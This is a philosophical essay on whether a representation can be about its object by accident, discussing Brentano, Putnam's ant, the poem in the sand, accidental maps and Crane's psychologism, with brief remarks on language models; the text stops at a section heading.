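# Can a representation be about its object by accident? Intentional content and the meaning of what AI systems say and compute

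## What is aboutness, and in what senses could it be accidental?

Intentionality, or aboutness, is the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives several examples. The belief that the weather in South Bend, Indiana, is dreary is about South Bend, the name "Saul Kripke" is about a particular philosopher, a curving blue stripe on a map of the town is about the St. Joseph River, and the needle of a car's fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. Most things lack this property. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that an iceberg is not about anything, although a belief can be about icebergs. Philosophers disagree over what makes the difference, and much of the modern argument concerns whether a thing could be about its object by accident, as when an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill.

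"Aboutness" is a plainer word for what philosophers call "intentionality," a term that misleads in English because it has no special tie to intending to do something. It comes from a Latin verb for pointing or stretching toward, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. An intention to finish an article by Friday is about a future action, but a fear or a memory is about something just as much.

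### Brentano's thesis

The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He observed that in judging we affirm or deny something, and in loving or hating we love or hate something. He took this directedness to be the mark of the mental and wrote that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". Later philosophers usually state his thesis as saying that all mental states, and only mental states, have aboutness. Speaks stresses that this is a substantive claim that could turn out false, since nothing in the meaning of "about" ties it to minds.

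Aches and moods are a problem for the claim that all mental states are about something, because it is hard to say what a toothache is about. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), Tim Crane responds by comparing two pains that feel exactly alike except that one seems to be in the right hand and the other in the left. The pains differ in which part of the body they are directed at, so pains have some aboutness, even if the nagging quality of a toothache is not about anything.

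The "only" half looks less plausible, because words, maps and fuel gauges are about things and none of them is a mental state. Brentano's defenders reply that such things get their aboutness from minds. This reply relies on the distinction between original and derived aboutness, explained below.

Brentano also held that nothing non-mental could explain aboutness. Most recent philosophers reject this claim. They follow Jerry Fodor, who remarked that physicists will never list aboutness as a basic property alongside charge and spin, so if it is real "it must really be something else". Theories of content are attempts to identify that something else.

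### Vehicle, content and error

Any ordinary representation has two sides. There is the thing that does the representing, such as a line of ink, a spoken word or a pattern of activity in a brain, and philosophers call it the vehicle. Then there is the content, which is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents things as being. One content can have different vehicles: a shopper may write "eggs" on a slip of paper or simply remember to buy eggs. (Whether every thought has a vehicle that one can separate from its content is a disputed question.)

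The content of a single vehicle can also change. Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine that American engineers build to accept U.S. quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into an internal state, Q, whose content is roughly that a quarter is present. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as U.S. quarters, so they also put the machine into Q. If someone ships the machine to Panama, and the operator there chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, Q now has the content that a quarter-balboa is present, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

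A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the machine into Q, which then misrepresents the slug as a coin. To misrepresent something is to represent it as being a way it is not. A simpler example is a fuel gauge stuck at "full" when the tank is empty. What counts as an error depends on the content, so it changes when the machine is moved to Panama, where Q misrepresents a genuine U.S. quarter just as it misrepresents a slug.

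Representations differ from mere evidence in that they can be wrong. Smoke is a sign of fire, but if a theatre machine produces the smoke and someone in the audience infers a fire, only the person has made a mistake. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories which model aboutness on natural signs like this have had great difficulty accounting for error.

Content is also more fine-grained than the object. Suppose that Jones is the Mad Strangler, but his neighbours do not know it. A neighbour may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Both beliefs would be about the same man, but they would differ in content. Philosophers reserve "reference" for the relation to the man himself, and many of them hold that content determines reference, so a name or a thought picks out its object because of its content.

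Thoughts about things that don't exist raise an old puzzle. People have believed in Poseidon, and chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things. If aboutness is a relation between a thought and an object, it is an odd one, because ordinary relations need both parties to exist. Nobody can sit on a chair that doesn't exist, but somebody can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one. Brentano came to doubt that thinking of something is a true relation, and in 1911 he suggested the term "quasi-relational".

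Dennett and Haugeland reject the suggestion that a belief about Poseidon is about the believer's idea of Poseidon. An atheist can agree that the idea exists, and a person who wants a huge diamond already has the idea of one. The suggestion seems even less plausible when the object exists, because the belief that London is crowded is about a city, not something in the believer's head. Crane (2001), in *Intentional objects*, quotes John Searle making the same point about someone who admires President Carter. The object of the admiration is Carter himself, not an intermediary between him and the admirer.

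Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Intentionality a Relation?* describes three views of aboutness. On the Naive View, aboutness is a relation to ordinary things and facts, which makes it hard to explain thoughts about Poseidon, who doesn't exist. On the Abstract Contents View, it is a relation to abstract entities that exist independently of any mind. On the Aspect View, contents are aspects of the thinker's own states, so thinking of Poseidon is a way of being rather than a relation to something else.

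However that dispute is resolved, "Zeus" has a content that picks out nobody. This is different from misrepresenting something that exists. A person who believes that London is deserted has a false belief about London, whereas the name "Zeus" has no bearer to misrepresent. Both cases also differ from the iceberg, which has no content at all.

### Original, derived and intrinsic aboutness

A printed sentence reporting Napoleon's exile to Elba is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language that people use to communicate about him. Its aboutness is derived, meaning that it comes from another representation or from a mind. A historian's belief that Napoleon went to Elba seems different, because it can be about Napoleon without anyone reading the historian's brain or agreeing on a convention for it. Aboutness that does not come from another representation or mind is called original.

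The best-known account of this borrowing, which Speaks traces to Paul Grice and others, has two steps. First, what a speaker means on an occasion depends on the belief the speaker intends to produce in the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people also use language in private thought, and that much ordinary talk seems to happen without such elaborate intentions. The details remain in dispute, but most philosophers accept that the aboutness of language can be explained in some way by the aboutness of mental states.

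With this distinction, the "only" half of Brentano's thesis becomes the claim that only mental states have *original* aboutness. This claim is hard to test because, as Crane remarks in the Routledge entry, if a computer turned out to have original aboutness, it would be natural to say that the computer had a mind. He allows one exception, for philosophers who think aboutness is based on non-mental causal patterns, since on their view it could occur without a mind.

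Dennett rejects original aboutness. He argues that a remembered shopping list has exactly the same status as a written one, and that people are in this respect very elaborate drinks machines. On his view, facts about function and interpretation settle what a brain state means, just as they settle what Q means, and there is no deeper fact. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) responds to a related paper of Dennett's and argues that it fails to establish, for the contents of thoughts, that humans lack original aboutness or that there is no such thing. Dennett's comparison does show that one cannot simply assume the distinction between original and derived aboutness marks a deep divide in nature. The distinction remains useful for sorting cases even if he is right, because the printed sentence plainly depends on readers and writers in a way that the historian's memory does not.

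"Original" and "intrinsic" mean different things, though writers often use them interchangeably. A property is intrinsic if a thing has it because of what that thing is like in itself, regardless of anything else. Francescotti (1999), in *How to Define Intrinsic Properties*, takes this rough definition from David Lewis and notes that philosophers still disagree about a precise one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* gives being a widow as an example of a property that is not intrinsic. Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, and would have done so however far away she was and whatever was going on inside her.

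Aboutness can be original without being intrinsic. According to the causal theory that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes, a person's concept of a horse picks out horses because encounters with horses first produced it. A horse is not a representation and does not deliberately give the concept meaning, so the concept's aboutness is original, meaning that it does not derive from anything else's aboutness. But it is not intrinsic, because it depends on the horses, just as being a widow depends on having had a spouse who died.

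The Aspect View offers an example of intrinsic aboutness. If thinking of Poseidon consists in being in a state with a certain aspect, and that aspect depends on nothing outside the thinker, then the thought is about Poseidon by its own nature alone. Intrinsic aboutness would always be original, because a thing that represents by its own nature does not get its aboutness from another mind. But original aboutness is not always intrinsic, as the horse concept shows.

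The difference matters for reading recent work on AI. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether language models have "intrinsic meaning", that is, meaning that does not depend on outside interpreters. They mean original aboutness, since they argue that causal and historical relations to the world can supply it, which would be a contradiction if "intrinsic" had Lewis's sense.

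### Three ways of being accidental

A representation might be accidental in origin, meaning that the process that produced it neither aimed at a match with the object nor was selected for one. For example, a coffee stain may have the outline of Ireland though nobody drew it and nothing selected it for the likeness.

Second, people may mean that the link between the item and its object is contingent and external to the item. The letters of "Churchill" could have named somebody else, or nobody, and examining the ink would not reveal whose name they are. Bordini (2024), in *Something about the Question of Aboutness*, describes lines, shapes and signs in general as representing through some contingent relation to what they represent. Such a link need not be a fluke. When a caricaturist sets out to draw Churchill and succeeds, the link between the drawing and the man is deliberate, though it is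 as external to the ink as it is for the name.

A representation can also be true by luck. Suppose someone who has no idea on which day of the week Churchill was born guesses Monday. The guess is true by accident, since his birthday, 30 November 1874, was a Monday. But it is not *about* Churchill by accident. A guess of Tuesday would also have been about him, though false. The guess has to be about Churchill already before luck can make it true or false of him.

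A representation can also have an accidental origin without being about its object by accident. For example, someone explaining wartime politics on a beach picks up a pebble and says, "Let this be Churchill." The sea shaped the pebble independently of Churchill, but the pebble stands for him during the conversation because the speaker has decided that it will. Even if the pebble happens to look like him, that coincidence is not what makes it stand for him.

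Dennett holds that if a drinks machine reaches Panama by sheer coincidence and no one has chosen it for balboas, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, even though the machine works perfectly. Once the local operators notice how useful it is and start using it for balboas, its later acceptances do have the content that a balboa is present. The earlier and later events are physically alike, but the later ones have a history of selection, which on his view turns a coincidental match into a representation.

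The controversy about accidental aboutness is therefore about accidental origin, specifically whether a chance match could be enough by itself to make one thing about another. If "accidental" meant only "contingent and external", the answer would clearly be yes, since every name would qualify. The senses are still connected. Anyone who thinks that a mental state is intrinsically about its object has to accept that such a state could arise by chance and still be about that object, because its own nature would be enough however it came to exist. Those who think the link is external have to explain what it is. Crane, in *On the Explanation of Intentionality*, calls this demand the "question of aboutness" (what makes it the case that any such mental state is about something) and disputes the common assumption that every explanation of aboutness has to answer it.

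### Language models

In 1987 Dennett and Haugeland imagined an encyclopedia inside a computer that answered typed questions, and they reported the common verdict that its aboutness would be derived, like a book's. The same question arises for a language model, but nobody enters its answers one by one. A language model is a large neural network, a web of simple numerical units with adjustable connection strengths called parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, has over 100 billion of them. The system first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, the network then estimates how probable every possible next token is. During training, a program compares the estimate with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable in that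 context. After many repetitions, tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. Developers usually then train the model further on feedback. People or automatic checks score its answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In use, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The parameters normally stay fixed during use, but the activations, the numerical values inside the network as it processes an input, change from one input to the next.

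## Why does an accidental likeness seem to be about nothing?

### Putnam's ant

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), with an ant that crawls over a patch of sand and leaves a line behind it. By chance, the line curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam asks whether the ant has traced a picture that depicts Churchill, and he expects most people to say, on a little reflection, that it has not. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him.

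Putnam concludes that similarity to Churchill is not sufficient for representing him. The line resembles him as closely as a caricature needs to, yet it represents nobody. He adds that similarity is not necessary either, because the printed words "Winston Churchill" represent the man without looking like him.

Pictures might still need some likeness to their objects even if printed words don't, because a name represents its object without depicting it. Bad portraits are better evidence. If a child draws Churchill and the result looks like a potato, it is still a picture of Churchill, though a poor one. A defender of resemblance could reply that even this drawing has two dots for eyes, and that a drawing with no likeness at all would be a symbol rather than a picture. Perhaps depiction does need a little resemblance. But resemblance is still not enough for depiction, because the ant's line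 has plenty of it and is not a picture.

There are other reasons to doubt that resemblance is enough. Resemblance is symmetric, so Churchill looks like the caricature as much as it looks like him, but he is not a picture of it. Resemblance is also too common. Two copies of the same newspaper are almost perfectly alike, but neither is about the other. And if the ant's line looks like Churchill, it also looks like an actor made up to play Churchill, and nothing in the sand makes it a picture of Churchill rather than the actor. Putnam makes this point by saying that the line does not "in itself" represent one thing rather than another.

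Putnam then considers two variations. If the ant had seen Churchill, been skilled enough to draw him and done so on purpose, the line would have represented him. But if the line had accidentally taken the shape of the letters WINSTON CHURCHILL, it would not have represented him, even though the same shape does so in almost any book.

### The poem in the sand

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels give a longer example of accidental words. Someone walking on a beach sees squiggles in the sand, steps back and finds that they spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". The walker can read the stanza, and may even recognise it, without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first.

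The walker now needs an explanation. Perhaps the sea is alive and writes poetry, or Wordsworth's ghost haunts the shore, or erosion and the movement of water through the sand produced the marks mechanically. Knapp and Michaels think that every explanation will involve either an agent with intentions or an accident. If it was an accident, they hold, the marks only resemble words and are not a poem. The walker had been assuming an author, such as someone with a stick, even while seeming to read a text without one.

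A small submarine then surfaces offshore and people in lab coats climb out. One of them looks at the beach through binoculars, shouts that it worked and calls for another try. The walker will probably go back to thinking that the marks are words. Knapp and Michaels point out that this change of mind comes from new evidence that the marks had an author, not from a new theory of language.

Their verdict on the accidental stanza is less secure than Putnam's on the ant's line, because anybody who knows English can work out what the stanza would mean if someone had written it. In Grice's terms, no speaker means anything by the accidental stanza. But whether the marks are English words with their usual meanings depends on what a word is. They are if a word is a type of shape, but they are only look-alikes if each use of a word has to descend from earlier uses.

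Knapp and Michaels rule out the first option because they claim that the meaning of a text simply is what its author intended. Slips of the tongue are hard to reconcile with this claim. Suppose someone means to say that a meeting is on Thursday but says "Tuesday". The spoken sentence is about Tuesday, whatever the speaker had in mind. Knapp and Michaels could insist that the speaker's meaning was Thursday, but they would then need another word for the sentence's content, which would differ from what the speaker intended.

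Both options, however, give the same answer to the question of accidental aboutness. Even if the waves did write English words, those grooves in the sand would mean something only because people have spoken English.

The essay was controversial for a different reason. It used the beach example to argue that literary theory serves no real purpose. Some critics found this scandalous, according to the publisher's description of *Against Theory*, the Critical Inquiry volume named after the essay. *What if?*, a reply by one of the critics Michaels has written about, notes how many of his later texts return to the example.

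### The argument in steps

Both cases rest on one line of reasoning, which is easiest to state for a map:

1. An exact duplicate of a real map of London could come into being by chance.
2. The chance duplicate would not be about London or anything else.
3. So the real map's own shape is not what makes it about London.
4. So something outside the map makes it about London.

The first step claims only that such an accident is possible. Suppose a faulty printer divides a page into a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and blackens each cell with a probability of one half. Its chance of printing the pattern of a given map is 1 in 2^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^301,030. This is extremely small but not zero, and it is the same for every other pattern.

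The argument also works with shorter odds. A program that strings together six letters at random will produce "london" about once in 309 million (26^6) attempts, or about every five minutes at a million attempts a second.

Because a detailed likeness is so unlikely to arise by chance, anyone who found a detailed map of London on a beach would be right to infer that a mapmaker had produced it, just as the submarine is good evidence of an author. But in this argument we assume that the sheet did arise by chance, so the question is only whether it would then be about London.

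The second step is the most open to challenge because it relies on a judgement about an imaginary case. Putnam reports what most people would say about the case but offers no survey. Some people may say that there *is* a picture of Churchill in the sand. They might mean only that the line looks like him, which nobody denies. If they mean that it depicts him, they have to explain why it depicts him and not the actor.

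They also have to explain what would count as a mistake. Suppose the accidental map shows one bridge fewer than London has. It could be a slightly wrong map of London or a correct map of an imaginary city. With a printed map, we can ask which city the mapmaker was mapping, but this map had no mapmaker. Since representations can be wrong, it is a serious difficulty that nothing settles what this one would be wrong about.

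We can reach the conclusion without judging any chance product to be about nothing. *Norms of Intentionality*, a philosophical paper on whether content depends on norms, describes two drawings of Eugene, Oregon. Joe draws a detailed map of the city from memory, and Frank bets him that he will get something significant wrong. José, a city planner, uses current maps and photographs to draw up a plan that would leave much of the city unchanged. By coincidence, the two sheets are molecule-for-molecule duplicates. Frank wins his bet, because Joe has made mistakes in exactly those parts of the city that José proposes to change. Joe's map is wrong about Eugene as it is, but the same lines are not mistakes in José's plan, because there they show what those parts should become.

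If shape fixed everything about how a sheet represents, the two sheets could not differ in this way. They may still share a content, namely Eugene laid out in a certain way, and differ only in what their makers do with it, as "You are shutting the door" and "Shut the door!" might be said to share a content. But simpler drawings can also differ in their objects. If one person on the beach draws a circle to stand for the sun and another draws one to stand for a coin, the circles are about different things even if they match grain for grain.

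The third step follows from what "intrinsic" means. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, so if the real map were about London by its own nature alone, the duplicate would be too. Being legal tender is not intrinsic either. A sheet of paper that happened to match a ten-pound note down to the last fibre would not be legal tender, because the Bank of England never issued it. The step shows that the map's shape is not *sufficient* to make it about London, not that the shape is irrelevant. If a sheet is a map of London, its lines determine where it places the Tower, just as the figure printed on a genuine note determines how much the note is worth.

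The fourth step also assumes that the real map is about London and that something makes it so. Most people will grant both. But what makes it so could be almost anything the real map has and the duplicate lacks, such as a maker who had London in mind, a causal chain leading back to London's streets, or a practice of reading such sheets in a certain way. The argument establishes only that aboutness is not intrinsic to marks.

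### Is the missing ingredient an intention?

Many people take the ant to show that a picture needs somebody who means it as one. *Does AI understand?*, a 2025 Harvard Gazette article, says the ant would need to know about Churchill, lines and sand. Putnam thought intention was an obvious answer but not a sufficient one. To intend a line to represent Churchill, a person must already be able to think about Churchill, so this answer relies on thoughts being about things to explain how lines can be. *Brains in a Vat*, a critical paper on Putnam's chapter, presents the ant as the start of his argument for a causal theory of reference, which holds that words refer to things partly through causal connections with them.

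The submarine does not settle the matter in favour of intention either. When the people in lab coats appear, the walker learns at the same time that the marks had authors who meant to produce them, that those authors probably speak English, and that the marks probably descend from a printed copy of Wordsworth's poem. Any of these facts might be what turns the marks into words.

In other cases, something seems to be a representation even though nobody intended to make it. Suppose a printer's plate of the poem falls off a ship, washes up, and presses the first stanza into wet sand. Nobody intended those marks, but it seems natural to say that a stanza by Wordsworth is on the beach. Or suppose a shorted cable sets off a camera on a roof, and the camera takes a sharp photograph of London. Nobody meant to take that picture, but it still seems to be a picture of London. These cases count only against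 the idea that every representation needs its own intention, because somebody wrote the poem and somebody designed the camera to take pictures. A defender of intention can still make the weaker claim that there must be an intention somewhere in the representation's history.

*Norms of Intentionality* proposes that an accidental likeness lacks the purpose of matching its object. On this account, a sheet of paper is a map of Eugene because its purpose is to match Eugene. A chair is not a map because its purpose is to support someone sitting down, and a map of Portland is not a map of Eugene because its purpose is to match Portland. José's plan is also about Eugene, but the city is supposed to come to match the plan rather than the reverse.

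On this view, having a purpose means being subject to certain standards, which is different from meeting them. A child who has never heard of chess may push the pieces around in a way that happens to follow the rules, but the child is not playing chess, well or badly. Similarly, a sheet may by accident meet the standards of a good map of Eugene, and people might even use it successfully as one, but it is still not a map because the standards do not apply to it. The account also covers bad maps, which are subject to the standards but fail to meet them.

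The paper compares this with the view that a map is a sheet whose features depend causally on the features of a place, so that if the streets had been different, the lines would have been too. That view would explain why the accidental map is not a map, but it has trouble with very inaccurate maps, whose lines may hardly depend on where the streets are. The paper accepts that a map of Eugene very plausibly needs *some* causal connection to Eugene, but a connection loose enough to include very inaccurate maps will also include sheets that are not maps.

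Purposes usually come from the intentions of designers or users, so in everyday cases the purpose account and the intention account agree, but they can disagree. The paper imagines a society that uses a substance to purify its members before the gods, whose anger they see in epidemics. The substance kills bacteria, and the society keeps using it because disease falls when it does. Killing bacteria may then be one of the substance's purposes, though no one in the society has ever heard of bacteria. If that is right, things can have purposes that nobody had in mind, and perhaps some representations can too. The paper presents the purpose account as the one that best fits how people ordinarily think about maps and beliefs, and defends it against one family of objections, but does not argue for it at length.

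### When someone adopts the ant's line

Suppose a passer-by ropes off the ant's line and puts up a sign that reads "Churchill". Some visitors complain that the chin is too weak. The line hasn't changed since the ant made it, but it now seems to work as a picture of Churchill.

The purpose account can explain the change, since it allows users as well as designers to give things purposes. On this view, someone who adopts an object as an artefact of some kind is committed, at least tacitly, to judging it by certain standards. The complaint about the chin makes sense as a criticism of the roped-off exhibit, though not of the ant, because the passer-by has presented the line as a likeness of Churchill. If the sign had named the actor instead, the same line would have been a picture of the actor, and the chin might have been right.

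This is consistent with saying that a sheet is not a map merely because people *could* use it as one. A flat rock is not a table just because it would make a good one, but it may become a table when a family starts eating meals on it. Adoption also doesn't give a thing meaning retroactively. The line was not a picture of Churchill during the hour before anyone saw it, just as Dennett's drinks machine did not represent balboas until someone in Panama used it for them.

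Some people will say that the exhibit is still not a portrait, because a portrait has to be made as one. They may be right about what the word means. If so, the passer-by has an object that stands for Churchill and looks like him without being a portrait of him, just as a pebble can stand for him without being a sculpture of him.

A harder case is the person who adopts the object by mistake. A tourist finds the accidental map of London, assumes that a publisher printed it and uses it to walk from Paddington to the Tower. The tourist never decided to make the sheet a map, but believes it already was one. If only makers can give a sheet its purpose, the tourist is wrong and has been lucky. If users can too, the tourist's reliance on the sheet may be enough, since the tourist would treat a missing street as an error. *Norms of Intentionality* does not decide between these answers, and ordinary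 usage probably doesn't either. Both are compatible with the duplicate argument, because on either one, any aboutness comes from people and not from the ink.

### The accidental map of London

The map in the numbered argument comes from a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Steven Byrnes had posted essays there that explain people's intuitions about their own minds in terms of the learning algorithms he thinks the brain runs. A commenter asked how a physical thing like the brain's cortex could be about anything. Byrnes compared this to asking whether a map of London still represents London when we think of it as ink on paper, and he doubted that the answer mattered.

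The commenter answered that the paper alone does not represent London, because an extremely unlikely accident could have produced the same object. A splash of ink that happens to look like Jesus does not represent Jesus either. According to the commenter, the real map represents London because somebody intended it to. The commenter also described a local who gives directions by holding up his right fist for the petrol station and his left fist for the next junction. The right fist represents the petrol station even if the listener misunderstands, so only the local's state of mind seems to matter.

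Byrnes replied that a clear case of representation, such as an ordinary map of London, has three features. Many details of the map match details of London, the map is useful for finding one's way around the city, and a process that tends to produce such matches explains why they match, for example a mapmaker trying to be accurate or a learning algorithm improving a model's predictions. An accidental map matches London and is useful, but no such process explains the match, so it is a borderline case of representation, much as a virus is a borderline case of a living thing. Byrnes thinks it wastes time to argue over whether a virus is "really" alive or whether the map "really" represents London. If two people agree on how the map came about and how well it fits the city, they can resolve any remaining disagreement by giving their two notions of representation different names.

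The commenter did not accept that the case was borderline. Borderline cases come from vagueness. Chess, for example, is a bit like a sport and a bit unlike one. But a randomly generated name does not partly refer to someone. The commenter compared the case to the examples Edmund Gettier made famous, in which a belief is true and justified but is not knowledge. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has such a belief, and philosophers treat it as a counterexample to defining knowledge as justified true belief, not as partial knowledge. The commenter also argued that if random strings and clouds represent nothing, neither does an accidental map, since it differs from them only in being much less likely.

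In his reply, Byrnes mostly declines to say what makes a map about London. He says that he isn't offering a definition that would cover every conceivable case, and that he doesn't think there is a theory of the kind the commenter wants. This is reasonable for printed maps, because the practical differences between a real map and its accidental twin are easy to describe without the word "represents". A tourist who knows that her map is an accident has no reason to trust the eleventh street she checks, even if the first ten were correct. With a surveyed map she would have a good reason, because the process that got ten streets right probably got the next one right as well.

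His three features do not undermine the duplicate argument, though, and even support a weaker version of it. The real map and the accidental one match London equally well and are equally useful, but Byrnes counts only the real one as a clear case. The difference must therefore lie in how they were made, not in the paper or ink. The argument's second step can then be weakened to say that the duplicate is not a *clear* case of something about London, and it still follows that the real map's shape alone does not make it a clear case. Byrnes could avoid this conclusion only by counting the two maps as equally good examples of representation.

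The three features work less well as a general description of representation. The commenter pointed out that a stone standing in for a lost chess piece need not match the piece in any detail, and that a diary in code may be of no use to anyone. Similarly, a map of London that is wrong about nearly everything neither matches the city nor helps anyone get around, but it is still a map of London, which is why it counts as wrong. Byrnes describes something closer to an accurate and reliable map than to maps in general.

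The commenter's case for intention is also incomplete. The example of the two fists shows that an intention can be enough to make one thing stand for another, but not that only an intention can do this. Byrnes's learning algorithm may be another way, since it can produce a match without anyone intending it. Later in the exchange, the commenter moved some way towards this view, allowing that representation might require some form of optimisation, though not always optimisation for resemblance.

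## Does the argument carry over from marks to minds?

If a line in the sand is a drawing of Churchill because an artist meant it as one, we still have to explain why the artist's intention is about Churchill. Intentions presumably depend on the brain, and brain cells are no more obviously connected to Churchill than grains of sand are.

A further intention can't explain why the artist's intention is about Churchill, because that further intention would need another to explain what it is about, and so on without end. People also don't seem to assign objects to their thoughts. Someone who hears a noise at night and thinks of burglars has not first decided which state of mind will stand for burglars.

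The usual way to stop this regress is to accept that some mental states have original aboutness and that marks get theirs from those states. The mental states might be about their objects by their own nature, or because of some outside relation, such as past contact with the objects. The duplicate argument ruled out the first possibility for maps. If it also works for thoughts, a theory of mind has to identify the outside relation that makes thoughts about their objects.

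### Putnam's premise

Putnam thought that the argument does work for thoughts. Bordini quotes him as saying that "what goes for physical pictures also goes for mental images", and Putnam extends the point to every mental representation. None of them, he holds, has a more necessary connection with its object than ink has. Crane breaks the reasoning into four steps, which Bordini sets out roughly as follows:

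1. No physical representation, such as a picture or a word, represents intrinsically.
2. What goes for physical representations goes for mental representations.
3. So no mental representation represents intrinsically.
4. So mental representations must represent through some connection that is not intrinsic to them.

Putnam's ant supports only the first step. One could try to do without the second by applying the duplicate argument directly to brains. By an extremely unlikely accident, a brain state might arise that exactly matches the state of someone thinking that London is crowded. The argument would then need the accidental state to be about nothing, which is much less obvious than it is for a sheet of paper. Nobody thinks that a map has experiences, but it might seem to the brain's owner that London is crowded. Putnam's premise is supposed to get from marks to minds without having to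 settle this harder case.

### Crane's objection

Crane argues that the premise makes sense only if we can separate a thought's vehicle from its content, as we can separate the ink of a map from what the map shows. He finds two reasons to think we can.

One is physicalism, the view that everything is physical or fixed by physical facts. On a physicalist account, as Bordini summarises Crane, certain events in the brain represent things in the environment, and the link between them is usually causal.

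The other reason is a model of thought as language, which Crane calls anti-psychologism. The name goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who wanted to keep psychology out of logic. *In Defence of Psychologism* (Crane 2012) illustrates Frege's view with his own analogy of someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon corresponds to a word's reference, the image inside the telescope to its sense, which many people can share, and the image on the observer's retina to a private "idea". Frege thought that a theory of meaning needs only reference and sense. Anti-psychologists about the mind treat thoughts in the same way and explain their aboutness through the conditions that make them true or false. Crane counts Fodor's theory as anti-psychologist because Fodor first supposes that there are sentences in a "language of thought" inside the head and then asks what gives them their meaning.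 Anyone who starts from inner sentences will naturally ask the same question about them that Putnam asks about ink marks.

Crane objects that physicalism and anti-psychologism are both substantial theories, and that a philosopher who rejects them need not accept an argument that depends on them. He also thinks they make Putnam's argument redundant. A physicalist already believes that brain states represent through relations to things outside them, and an anti-psychologist believes the same about inner sentences, so neither needs Putnam's ant example to be convinced.

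The charge that the argument is redundant for physicalists seems too quick. A physicalist could hold that conscious experiences are brain states and that they represent by their own nature. This may be hard to defend, but it doesn't contradict physicalism. So physicalism alone doesn't seem to entail Putnam's premise, and a physicalist may still learn something from his argument.

Crane concludes that a theory of mind need not answer the general question of what makes any mental state about something. He also rejects the usual demands that the answer avoid all notions that already involve aboutness and that it apply in broadly the same way to perception, desire, intention and other mental states. He still wants a naturalistic account of the mind.

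In *Aspects of Psychologism*, Crane replies to earlier critics by starting from the claim that the ultimate facts about aboutness include facts about how things consciously appear to a subject. He admits that taking consciousness for granted may look like "theft over honest toil", but says that his rivals who appeal to intrinsically conscious qualities make the same assumption.

One of those critics, Farid Masrour, asked about a subject who hallucinates a tower that looks just like the Eiffel Tower. By coincidence, a real tower that looks exactly the same stands where the hallucinated one seems to be. Crane agrees with Masrour that the subject is not perceiving the real tower. He doesn't think the subject is hallucinating the Eiffel Tower either, since the subject has never seen the Eiffel Tower or a picture of it, just as an Icelandic fisherman who has never met Crane's mother cannot hallucinate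 her. Crane thinks luck can't determine what a hallucination is of, but he doubts that any general condition determines what every thought is about.

This verdict still leaves Putnam right about a good deal. Crane accepts that two experiences could seem exactly the same and have different objects, so how things seem to a person doesn't determine which tower, if any, the experience is about. If experiences do represent something by their own nature, they represent how things appear, such as a tall iron tower straight ahead, and not a particular tower in Paris.

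In *On Crane's Psychologistic Account of Intentionality*, Mohammad Saleh Zarepour objects to Crane's further claim that aboutness is not a relation. Zarepour grants that the claim makes it easier to understand thoughts about things that don't exist, but argues that it has counterintuitive consequences for thoughts about things that do.

### Does the premise need either theory?

Bordini replies that philosophers have separated vehicles from contents in thought without being physicalists or modelling thought on language. Descartes and Locke both believed the mind is not physical, but held that people think by means of "ideas", items in the mind that stand for things outside it. Descartes pointed out that an engraving often represents a circle better with an oval than with another circle. He thought the same was true of images in the brain, so the problem was how they enable the soul to perceive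 things, not how they resemble those things. Bordini remarks that Putnam could have written something very similar.

These examples show that physicalism isn't necessary, but Crane claimed that the premise needs either physicalism or a linguistic model of thought. Descartes also compared sensations to words, which bring to mind things they don't resemble, so Crane could try to count him among those who model thought on language. David Hume is a better counterexample because he modelled ideas on pictures. He took them to be copies that represent their originals through a mixture of resemblance and causation, and his account doesn't require the mind to be physical.

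Hume shows that a person can hold the view without either commitment, but not that there is a good reason to hold it. Bordini acknowledges this and offers a methodological rule as a reason: "Assume that representation is a unitary phenomenon, unless proven otherwise." Investigators in other fields look for uniform explanations first and give them up when the evidence is against them. If we start by treating pictures and thoughts alike, and the ant example shows that pictures don't represent intrinsically, we have a provisional reason to think thoughts don't either. The rule doesn't favour physicalism or make Putnam's argument redundant, because on its own it gives no reason to deny that thoughts represent intrinsically.

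The strength of this provisional reason depends on what we already know about how marks and minds differ. The Moon and the planets shine by reflected light, but it would be a mistake to infer that the Sun does too, since their light comes from the Sun. Similarly, if marks get their aboutness from minds, we should expect minds to differ from marks in at least one relevant respect. This makes an inference from ink to thought weaker than an inference from one kind of ink to another. It doesn't show that thoughts represent intrinsically, since they could have original aboutness through causal contact with the world.

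Crane (2024), in *Explaining Intentionality*, groups his replies to Bordini and the other commentators under three themes: reductionism about aboutness, its metaphysics, and the method for investigating it. Bordini's rule belongs under the third. Because it holds only "unless proven otherwise", he then asks whether there is evidence that some mental states represent intrinsically.

### A brain in a vat

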